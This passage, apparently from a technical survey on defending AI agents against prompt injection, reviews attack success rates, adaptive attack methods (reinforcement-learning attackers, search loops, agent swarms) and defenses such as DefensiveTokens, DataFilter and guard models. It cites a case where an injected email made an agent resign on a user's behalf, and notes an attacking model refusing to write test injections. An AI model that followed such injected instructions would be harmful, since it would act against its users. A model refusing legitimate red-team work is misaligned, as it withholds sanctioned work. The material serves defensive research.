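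Some of the test conditions favor the defense. In the AgentDojo tests, the harness repeated the user's request as a small extra safeguard. The attackers in the table couldn't see the model's weights. The 8.8% figure is based on seven successful attacks in only 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%. On DTaP, the 7.6% rate is lower than GPT-5.5's 20.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's 8.1%, but each model ran in a different harness, which may account for part of the gap.

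Large developers can repeat the search for attacks for as long as they maintain a product. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outcomes instead of showing it correct answers. While planning an attack, this model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the draft and tries again before committing to a final version. Outside attackers don't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before they do.

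One attack it found was an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on attacks that currently succeed, and by December 2025 it had rolled out one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. The account gives no success rates from before or after the retraining, so it doesn't show how much the retraining helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

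Google similarly runs adaptive attacks continuously against successive versions of Gemini and uses the results to make the model more resistant, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

### Injection results in system cards

Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The Decoder reported results for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that some cases take few attempts to break and others resist almost everything this attacker tries. It also shows that a single-attempt rate is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will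 succeed. VentureBeat reached the same conclusion from a later Anthropic system card, in which persistent attackers succeeded more than half the time.

Results improved sharply in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports that attacks on an agent operating a computer succeeded 0.43% of the time with one attempt and extended reasoning, compared with 17.8% for the earlier Opus 4.6. In browser tests without extra safeguards, attackers breached one of 148 environments, compared with about 119 for Opus 4.6. With safeguards on, they breached none. Attacks on a coding agent succeeded 0.03% of the time with one attempt and ordinary reasoning, and never with safeguards on.

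The improvement was uneven from one release to the next. VentureBeat reported a 31% hijacking rate, before safeguards engaged, for the browser agent in Opus 4.8, released in May, in a test with 129 environments. The Decoder reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5, released in July. By the formula used earlier for certifying judges, no successes in 129 random cases would be consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%. On Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection, with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on that benchmark.

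According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports a low failure rate for injections typed directly into a chat but higher rates for those that arrive through tools and outside content. The higher rates are the relevant ones for the calendar assistant.

A buyer can't rank vendors by these figures. VentureBeat's comparison of four companies found that they use different tests and publish different kinds of documents. Anthropic reports results from outside benchmarks and an internal browser test, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives results from an internal test of connected services. The cards also don't isolate the effect of training against injection, because a new model usually reasons better than its predecessor and differs from it in many other ways.

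### DefensiveTokens: trained input for an unchanged model

Vendors who train resistance into a model give every customer the same tradeoff between security and usefulness. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a trained defense that each developer can switch on or off. Before a model processes text, it converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method adds five new tokens to the vocabulary, gives them random embeddings, and adjusts only those embeddings, about 20,000 numbers in all, to minimize StruQ's loss. To use the defense, the harness puts the five tokens before the rest of the input. If it leaves them out, the model behaves exactly as before.

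DefensiveTokens therefore occupy the same place as an optimized prompt but come from gradient training, like a weight-trained defense. The researchers compared them with prompt-based and weight-trained defenses on four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of the prompt-based defenses were written by hand. The reminder tells the model not to follow instructions in the data, and the sandwich restates the user's task after the data. A third came from TextGrad, an automated prompt search in which GPT-4o revised the system prompt over 150 steps.

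The table gives averages over the four models. Win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's on ordinary requests. The gradient attack had access to the weights and the defensive embeddings.

| Defense | Win rate | ASR, SEP | ASR, gradient attack | ASR, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 80% | 95% | 27% |
| Reminder | 27% | 74% | 98% | 33% |
| Sandwich | 30% | 64% | 100% | 13% |
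| TextGrad prompt | 21% | 49% | 69% | 16% |
| DefensiveTokens | 30% | 4% | 49% | 5% |
| StruQ, all weights trained | 28% | 1% | 29% | 1% |
| SecAlign, small set of added weights | 29% | 14% | 37% | 2% |

Against fixed attacks, the five tokens protected almost as well as the trained models and far better than every text prompt, with almost no loss of usefulness. Training the weights still gave better protection against the gradient attack and in tool use.

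TextGrad failed in different ways on two models, which its averages don't show. On Llama 3 8B, its prompt cut ASR on SEP from 79.1% to 3.5%, but the win rate on the same tasks fell from 50.0% to 1.1%, so the prompt had mostly stopped the model from doing them. On Qwen2.5 7B, ASR rose slightly with the prompt, from 87.1% to 90.2%.

This is one of the few direct comparisons between text found by search and trained numbers in the same position, and training clearly worked better. But it tested only small models and one search method. The GEPA search described earlier nearly eliminated memory poisoning on GPT-5.5 until the attack changed, so larger models may follow defensive text that these small ones could not.

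The designers attribute the advantage to the much larger range of values an embedding can take. In Llama 3.1 8B, the optimized embeddings were more than 100 times as large as those of ordinary tokens, so no choice of words is likely to reproduce them. The method therefore requires access to the model's internals, both to calculate gradients through the whole model and to input the embeddings directly instead of text. A vendor could do both and release the tokens as an option. The optimization took about an hour on four A100 chips.

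Five embeddings can't learn everything that a full set of weights can. Training a single token with SecAlign's preference loss cut the attack success rate to zero, but it also lowered the win rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 29.1% to 18.7%. With StruQ's simpler loss, the win rate was 28.4%.

### Who can use these methods

A business that runs its own open-weight model has the most options. It can download Meta-SecAlign in versions with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, both licensed for commercial use. It can also fine-tune another model on the injections that Chen, Peng and colleagues released, without running a new attack search. Meta-SecAlign stores its changes in a small set of added weights, which the business can scale up or down to adjust the balance between security and usefulness without further training. The business still has to make its harness put outside content in the data channel.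 It also has to retest the model after any later fine-tuning for other work, because that can weaken the model's resistance to injections.

A business that rents a closed model usually can't use these methods, because it can't calculate gradients, add embeddings or run preference training on the vendor's weights. It can instead choose a model whose system card reports low attack success rates for its kind of agent, measured over many attempts and with only the safeguards the business will have. It can also pass emails and web pages to the model as tool results, which OpenAI's models are trained to trust least, instead of pasting them into the user's message.

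## Testing defenses against an attacker who adapts

Testers running an adaptive test have to decide what the attacker knows, what it sees after each attempt, how many attempts it gets, and what counts as success. Each choice can change the measured attack success rate (ASR), so testers need to report all of them.

### Designing the test

Testers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, but they also have to decide how much the attacker knows about the task. The writer of the venue's email knows that the worker is waiting for a new meeting time, while someone who emails thousands of strangers knows only that some of them use assistants. Attackers may succeed about as often without knowing the task. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, injections meant to work on many tasks succeeded against GPT-5 4.7% of the time, compared with 4.5%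 for injections tailored to one task.

At a minimum, attackers learn whether they reached their goal. For example, an attacker who asks the agent to email them appointments will see whether the email arrives. Many tests also reveal the agent's reply, its tool calls, its reasoning or a guard's score, which all help a search program improve its next attempt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that showing the attacker the agent's reasoning raised the attack success rate on Gemini 3.8 Flash from 27% to 39%. Testing with detailed feedback is realistic for an agent on public sale, because attackers can open an account and practice on it, but it may overstate the danger to a company's private agent.

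A defense that withstands a short attack can fail if the attacker gets more attempts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker posing as the user attacked for up to 500 rounds. The strongest defenses that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, so a 200-round test would have missed the failure. With output filtering, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

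Evaluations should also repeat the whole search, because one run may be unlucky. For each case, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* ran four separate searches and tried each resulting injection six times. On GPT-5, injections designed to work across many tasks succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in 30% of cases. The 30% figure is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

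Code should determine whether an attack succeeded by checking what the agent did, as AgentDojo does. A program that searches for attacks also needs a finer score to guide it, often from a model acting as judge, but that score shouldn't be the final result. In the same experiments, only 29% of the attacks on GPT-5 that the judge counted as successful had worked. A search can also exploit flaws in its own scoring. Nasr and colleagues saw an attacking program raise its score by repeating a phrase until the target model echoed it. They checked their attacks by hand for such exploits.

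A failed attack may also mean that the attacker was weak or unwilling. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-5-mini as the attacking model, the attack success rate (ASR) of many-task injections against GPT-5 rose from 0.4% to 4.7%. In one early setup, 37% of GPT-5-mini's final injections were empty because the model had refused to write them. Testers can catch such problems by running the same attack on the undefended agent. If it fails there too, its failure against the defended agent is not evidence that the defense works.

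### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tried to break 12 well-known defenses. They used four versions of the same loop, in which the attacker proposes texts, scores them, and uses the most promising to propose better ones.

- **Gradients.** A program uses the target model's weights to choose replacement tokens. The researchers consider this method unreliable on language models and used it only against RPO, the optimized suffix against jailbreaks.
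- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model makes five attempts per session, in 32 sessions per case, and training rewards whatever worked. The model also reads the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense.
- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites promising injections, eight at a time, using the agent's responses and a critic model's scores. The search stops after 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, watching the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran.

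In the table, the fixed attack is one of AgentDojo's templates. The AgentDojo results are for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model. RPO and circuit breakers were tested against jailbreaks, and StruQ and DataSentinel were tested against injections in text tasks without tools.

| Defense | Kind | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
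| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Hand-written prompt | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Hand-written prompt | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Optimized prompt | – | 96% (gradients), 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Circuit breakers | Trained weights | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trained weights | – | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | Trained weights | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Guard model | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Guard model | 26% | 94% |
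| PIGuard | Guard model | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial guard | 28% | 90% |
| DataSentinel | Detector with a secret | – | over 80% |
| MELON | Second, hidden run | 0% | 89% |

Some of these defenses had done well in their designers' own tests. Meta-SecAlign had an ASR of about 2% on AgentDojo, and RPO's suffix had held up even against attacks optimized to beat it. For the two hand-written prompts, the paper's text reports ASRs as low as 1% against static attacks, but in the detailed results the 1% is for Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither prompt stopped most of the static attacks that worked on the undefended agent.

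The researchers explain the failures differently for each class. Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the outside text, which doesn't help if an injection presents the attacker's request as a necessary step in that task. They conclude that a carefully tuned prompt can block a fixed set of attacks, but they saw the same kinds of attack beat models with and without the prompts.

The trained models had learned from attacks prepared in advance, and many of the texts that defeated them imitated system-level instructions. Nasr and colleagues compare this training with that of image classifiers, which have become meaningfully resistant only through training that keeps searching for new attacks. The later SecPO results, described in the previous section, support that comparison.

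Guard models have the same weaknesses as other neural networks, and many of the injections that got past them looked like ordinary office messages. A detector that lacks the context can't flag such messages without also flagging many harmless ones. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The last two defenses depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. DataSentinel has a model repeat a secret key while reading the outside text and raises an alarm if the key doesn't appear. The attack changed the task while leaving the key intact. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases without information about how the defense worked,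 and in 95% with it.

### People and programs as attackers

People and the search program attacked the same 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. Much of the difference probably comes from comparing hundreds of people with a single run of one program. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

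The researchers noticed no completely new strategy among the program's attacks, which is a good reason to also recruit people. But the share of people's submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defense. In one challenge on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it. The guard probably did not help the attackers. Shorter attacks earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep submitting variations of one that already worked, which can inflate the success rate. Counting the scenarios that anyone broke avoids this problem.

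### What the 12 failures do not settle

The study refutes claims that these defenses are robust, but it doesn't show whether prompts or training work better. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the defenses, because they were tested on different tasks and each faced the attack that seemed most likely to beat it. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computation that would take. The guards also faced a better-informed attacker, who received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt.

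The AgentDojo results are easier to compare because they all used the same search program and a limit of 800 queries, but the ranking of the defenses still depends on the agent's model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% of cases against Spotlighting, 49% against PIGuard and 81% against Protect AI. RPO was the only prompt in the study produced by an automated search, and it was not designed for agents. The GEPA prompt for protecting an assistant's memory is closer to what an operator would use, but its protection also weakened on several models when the attack changed.

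### DataFilter: a guard that reads the user's request

A guard might do better if it were given the user's request. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to take the request and the outside text as input and return the text with any injection removed. The training data came from 19,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, some left clean and others with simple injections added at varying positions. An earlier version that wasn't given the request stopped every AgentDojo attack, but only by deleting everything that resembled an instruction.

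With GPT-4o as the agent, DataFilter reduced the ASR of the strongest fixed attack on AgentDojo from 42.5% to zero, and no fixed attack succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. Utility without an attack fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. The researchers also handwrote attacks that addressed the filter directly, and none succeeded on AgentDojo. But when they used the search attack from "The Attacker Moves Second", ASR rose to 83%.

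Part of that jump may come from a change of agent, because the figures for the search attack appear to come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hand-written attack was also weak, succeeding only 15.7% of the time even with no filter. A designer who tested only that attack could have reported a perfect score on an adaptive test.

The search attack succeeded slightly less often against DataFilter than against the prompted judge PromptArmor (93%) or PromptGuard (94%). Wang and colleagues also report success rates of 95% against sandwiching and 99% against Spotlighting. These two figures and the one for PromptGuard match the earlier study, and one of that study's authors supplied the results, so they aren't a separate confirmation. If the new tests used the same 80 cases, the attack succeeded in about eight fewer cases against DataFilter than against PromptArmor.

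Successful injections often looked like a step in the user's task. In one failure under a fixed attack, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the bill contained an injected instruction to make a bank transfer. Knowing the user's request doesn't help much when the attacker asks for the same kind of action.

### Retests on 2026 models

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested current models in November 2026. Their attacker is a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and can see one another's best attempts. Each agent gets 20 attempts, 320 in total. The 100 test cases use harmless goals, such as making an agent that is booking a tutoring session also log a health reading. Harmless goals test whether a model notices the injection, because a model that refuses a harmful request may have recognized only the harm. The attack success rates might therefore be higher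 than for openly malicious goals.

The researchers switched off all defenses outside the models, so the next table shows only the models' own resistance. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
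| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon resists attacks far better than the other models, but testing it with only the weaker attacker would have made it look invulnerable. Its attack success rate also more than doubled when the limit on attempts rose from 150 to 320. Attackers that learn from one case to the next can do better still. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker succeeded in 66% of cases with a fixed collection of known strategies, and in 95% when it started with an empty collection and added each success.

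Human-written attacks seem to be getting less effective against the best models, though the evidence is indirect. Attacks reused from a public contest run by Gray Swan succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Even if the people who wrote these attacks were adapting at the time, the reused attacks are fixed, so this result doesn't show how the models would fare against the same people today.

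A smaller experiment left Google's outside defenses on. A version of the swarm, with GLM-5.3 as the attacking model and a limit of 25 attempts per case, succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 AgentDojo cases. A publicly available attack tool succeeded in two. The tasks, attacker and attempt limit differ from those in the table, so the low success rates can't be credited to the outside defenses.

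*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found that defensive prompts reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 100% to 1% in non-adaptive tests. A search program that couldn't see the defense's wording then found, within 50 queries, an injection that always got past the strongest single prompt. Another search failed to break Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries, but it used GPT-4.1-mini as the attacking model. That failure is weak evidence of Sonnet 5's strength, given how much the attacker mattered in the Google DeepMind tests.

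A comparison of prompts, guards and trained weights should give each attack the same budget against every defense. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They ran six adaptive attacks with fixed settings against each defense, on two small open-weight models. Four of the attacks were explicitly limited to between 80 and 260 queries per case. One of the defenses is their own, RETA, which trains the agent to check before each action whether that action follows from the user's request. The attacks used in RETA's training are generated by a program that is rewarded for varied strategies as well as for success.

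The table averages ASR over the attacks in each column.

| Defense | Qwen3-4B, fixed | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 2.5% | 18.8% |
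| Meta-SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Training the agent's weights works best against adaptive attacks. Sandwiching beats both guards on both models under these attacks, even though PIGuard looks far better than sandwiching against fixed ones. On Qwen3-4B, RETA has a lower attack success rate (ASR) than Meta-SecAlign, but the agent completed fewer of the user's tasks under adaptive attack (55.8%, compared with 69.2% for Meta-SecAlign).

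The adaptive attackers in this comparison were weak. The researchers chose 40 cases for each model in which a simple fixed attack had already succeeded on the undefended agent. The adaptive attacks succeeded in an average of only 32% of those cases on undefended Qwen3-4B and 14% on Llama. A capable attacker would choose the strongest attack, and on undefended Qwen3-4B that was the search attack, which succeeded in 57.5% of cases. The order of the defenses might change against a stronger attacker. Both prompts were also hand-written, so the results don't show where an optimized prompt would rank.

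### Raising the attacker's cost

A defense that eventually fails may still be worth having if attacks on it take too many resources. Nasr and colleagues accept that many real protections work only because breaking them would take too much computation, and that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers. But they don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

Their own results give a rough idea of how much harder the 2025 defenses made attacks. The table shows the share of AgentDojo cases that the search broke within 800 queries, followed by the median number of queries it needed in those cases.

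| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 13 queries | 75%, 58 queries |
| Spotlighting | 99%, 14 | 47%, 73.5 |
| Sandwiching | 95%, 14 | 69%, 38 |
| PromptGuard | 94%, 21 | 75%, 45 |
| Model Armor | 90%, 22 | 56%, 76 |
| Protect AI | 90%, 30 | 81%, 81 |
| PIGuard | 71%, 46 | 49%, 82 |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the prompts barely increased the number of queries the attacker needed, while the guards raised the median from 13 to between 21 and 46. Training had a similar effect, raising the median from 14 for Llama 3.3 70B to 37 for Meta-SecAlign. Switching from Gemini to GPT-5 Mini, with no defense on either, raised it from 13 to 58. A program can easily make a few dozen attempts, although that many might discourage someone writing each email by hand.

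These medians can understate how well a defense works because they leave out the cases that the search never broke. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the search broke only 47% of cases, so the median over all cases is more than 800 queries, not 73.5. The share of cases still unbroken after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, with and without the defense, would be more informative.

Counting queries also ignores the fact that an attacker can develop an injection once and send it to many people. In one of the GPT-4.1-mini searches, *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* found an injection that worked on all 120 tasks held out from the search. Suppose an attack costs *C* to develop and *c* to send to each of *n* targets, succeeds with probability *s*, and earns *V* per success. It is profitable if

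*n* × *s* × *V* > *C* + *n* × *c*.

Suppose a stolen calendar is worth $1, an attack succeeds 2% of the time, and sending it is free. An attacker with 1,000 targets earns $20, and one with 100,000 earns $2,000. A defense that raises the cost of developing the attack from $5 to $500 deters the first attacker but not the second.

Failed attempts may set an attacker back more if someone notices them. A guard that logs an injection attempt gives the operator a chance to block the sender or retrain the guard, whereas an agent that silently ignores the injection leaves the sender free to try again. This benefit shrinks if the attacker can practice unobserved on a separate account, or on a copy of a guard whose weights are public. A test of how much harder a defense makes attacks should therefore record how many attempts the attacker makes on the live system before the operator reacts.

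Targets also become easier to break as attacking models improve. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, replacing the weakest Gemini attacker with the strongest raised the share of cases broken within 150 attempts from 21% to 69%, with no change to the target. An estimate of how hard a target is to break therefore needs to include the date and the name of the attacking model, and the operator has to repeat it when better models appear.

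To show that a defense deters real attackers, an operator would also need evidence from actual use. The operator could randomly assign the defense to some of many similar agents and compare how many attacks each group receives, how many succeed, and how much each successful attack harms the victim. Attackers who can't tell the groups apart would keep sending the same attacks to both, so the trial could miss the deterrent effect of a defense that everyone knows is in place.

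## Checking performance on unfamiliar attacks, tasks and models

A defense can fail even when nobody has tailored an attack to it. This can happen if attackers disguise their instructions in a new way, the worker uses the calendar assistant for a different kind of document, or the operator moves the assistant to a newer model. Testing the defense under one of these changes reveals little about how it will perform under the others.

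### Three changes and how to test them

| What changes | What stays the same | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Tasks, documents and model | Keep every example of one attack family out of the search or training, then test on that family |
| Tasks or domain | Attack families and model | Keep out a whole topic or source of documents, including its harmless examples |
| Underlying model | Attacks and tasks | Run the finished defense on a model that played no part in making it |

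Many published scores come from a random split, in which researchers shuffle all their examples and set some aside for testing. This doesn't test performance on unfamiliar attacks, tasks or models, because the test examples share their sources, templates and attack types with the training examples.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) uses the split for new attacks with four families of attack that try to extract an agent's system prompt. It trains a detector on three families, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this for each family. The detector caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks on average, with no false alarms. But all four families have the same goal, and the harmless prompts came from one pool, so only the attack method was new.

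Testing a guard in a new domain requires harmless text from that domain, because the guard may block ordinary work there. Some of that text should resemble attacks, as in a prompt search. One test in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) pairs injections from one dataset with harmless prompts from another that are deliberately hard to tell from attacks.

Replacing the agent's model affects each kind of defense differently. The new model may follow an optimized agent prompt less well than the old one did. A guard model has separate weights, so it still classifies the same text the same way, but the new agent may follow more of the injections that the guard misses. A defense trained into the agent's weights is lost with the old model, and the developer has to repeat the training.

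*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much a random split between training and test data can overstate performance. Fomin trained linear probes, which read a model's internal activity, on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. With a random split, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, was 99.6%. It fell to 91.2% when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Across four underlying models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

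A likely reason is that the probes partly learned to recognize datasets. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and 11 of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognizing one of those datasets was enough to classify its prompts correctly. The guards that associated Wikipedia's style with attacks had learned a similar shortcut. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

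Holding out a dataset usually changes both the attacks and the domain, so it doesn't show which one caused a drop in performance. An operator can find out by testing new attacks in familiar documents, familiar attacks in new documents, and then new attacks in new documents. None of these tests replaces testing against an adaptive attack, as Fomin also points out.

### Small trained classifiers against a prompted 8B model

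In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (October 2026) compared small trained classifiers with a larger model, Ministral 3 8B Instruct, which received a system prompt but no training. They trained an encoder and a decoder, each with 400 million parameters, on 29,095 user prompts from Aegis 2.0, a collection with human safety labels. They produced eight kinds of classifier by varying the model, how much of it they trained and what it output. The task was to flag unsafe user prompts, so the results apply to jailbreaks and harmful requests, not to injections in an agent's email.

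The table uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts passed. Guessing scores 50%.

| Test set | Measure | Eight trained classifiers | Prompted 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, held-out examples | Balanced accuracy | 78.0–84.6% | 76.8% |
| WildJailbreak, mostly adversarial rewrites | Balanced accuracy | 54.5–69.6% | 77.7% |
| ToxicChat, real user traffic | Balanced accuracy | 75.4–86.3% | 80.2% |
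| OR-Bench, harmless prompts that look harmful | Wrongly flagged | 27.1–66.0% | 2.6% |
| OR-Bench, toxic prompts | Caught | 72.4–93.0% | 94.7% |

Every trained classifier beat the prompted model on familiar data, although most of the leads were small compared with their uncertainty. All of the classifiers trailed it by 8 to 23 points on adversarial jailbreaks, and they flagged 27–66% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, compared with 2–3% for the 8B model. The results overlapped on ToxicChat, so the prompted model was not always better in a new domain.

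Raising a classifier's threshold can make it block fewer harmless prompts, but it doesn't change the order in which the classifier ranks prompts. If it scores a harmless question at 0.9 and a jailbreak at 0.6, no threshold will pass the question and block the jailbreak. Alderete and colleagues checked the rankings of the four classifiers that output a score. On WildJailbreak, the best of them had an AUC of about 77%, compared with 90% for the 8B model.

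They also set each classifier's threshold to catch the same share of unsafe prompts as the 8B model. The classifiers then flagged 20–50% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 5% for the 8B model, and 30–87% of OR-Bench's, compared with 2.65%. Raising the thresholds would reduce these false alarms, but the classifiers would then miss more unsafe prompts than the 8B model does.

The gap narrowed when one decoder was trained to follow its verdict with a one-sentence explanation. It wrongly flagged 29% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, down from 66% when trained to write only a verdict, and its accuracy on WildJailbreak rose from 55.7% to 69.0%. The explanation came after the verdict and couldn't influence it at test time, so the benefit came from training. Training with a fixed sentence of similar length did not improve accuracy on familiar data, which suggests that the content of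 the explanations mattered.

Alderete and colleagues also found that results on unfamiliar data varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The classifier that did best on familiar data had a standard deviation across runs of 0.4 points on that data, but 8.8 points for false alarms on OR-Bench. A developer who trains a guard only once and tests it only on familiar data could easily miss a bad run. Even writing the familiar prompts in capital letters lowered accuracy by 8 to 23 points.

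This experiment doesn't show that prompting generalizes better than training. The prompted model was about 20 times as large, came from another family and may have seen the public test sets during its original training. Its prompt also didn't come from an automated search, so the results don't show how well an optimized prompt would do. Separating the effect of the method from that of model size would require fine-tuning the 8B model on the same 29,095 examples.

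Small trained classifiers sometimes outperform other models on unfamiliar data. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), an encoder from the same Ettin family beat Llama Guard 3 and 4 and some prompted judges on a test set unlike its training data, though it trailed the strongest judges. It classified replies together with the questions that prompted them, and the judges' labels often conflicted.

### Guard models on public and new prompts

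Popular test sets may resemble a guard's training data or be part of it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or academic work.

The first three columns of results below show accuracy on all prompts for nine of the models. The last two use each guard's overall results to estimate the share of harmful prompts it caught. These estimates are ranges because they allow for any result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

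| Guard model | Public accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
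| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The drops in accuracy overstate the problem for some guards because the two sets contain different mixes of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, while 135 of the 145 new ones are harmful. LlamaGuard-3-8B passes almost everything, so it gets the harmless prompts right and its accuracy falls when a set has a smaller share of them. It caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point drop doesn't show that it was worse at catching the new attacks. Qwen3Guard did get worse, catching about 90% of the public attacks but only about a third of the new ones.

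A small drop in detection rate from public to new attacks doesn't make a guard the best choice. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B might suit a deployment that expects new attacks, but Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught roughly as many of them, caught far more of the public attacks and raised fewer false alarms. In 11% of its responses, the 3.2 model also answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict, sometimes with harmful content.

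With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, and some categories have as few as ten prompts. Young also wrote the new prompts to be hard for guards, so the prompts don't represent the attacks a deployed guard would receive. The results can't show whether Qwen3Guard had memorized public prompts or only learned to recognize their style.

### Prompted judges on a private test set

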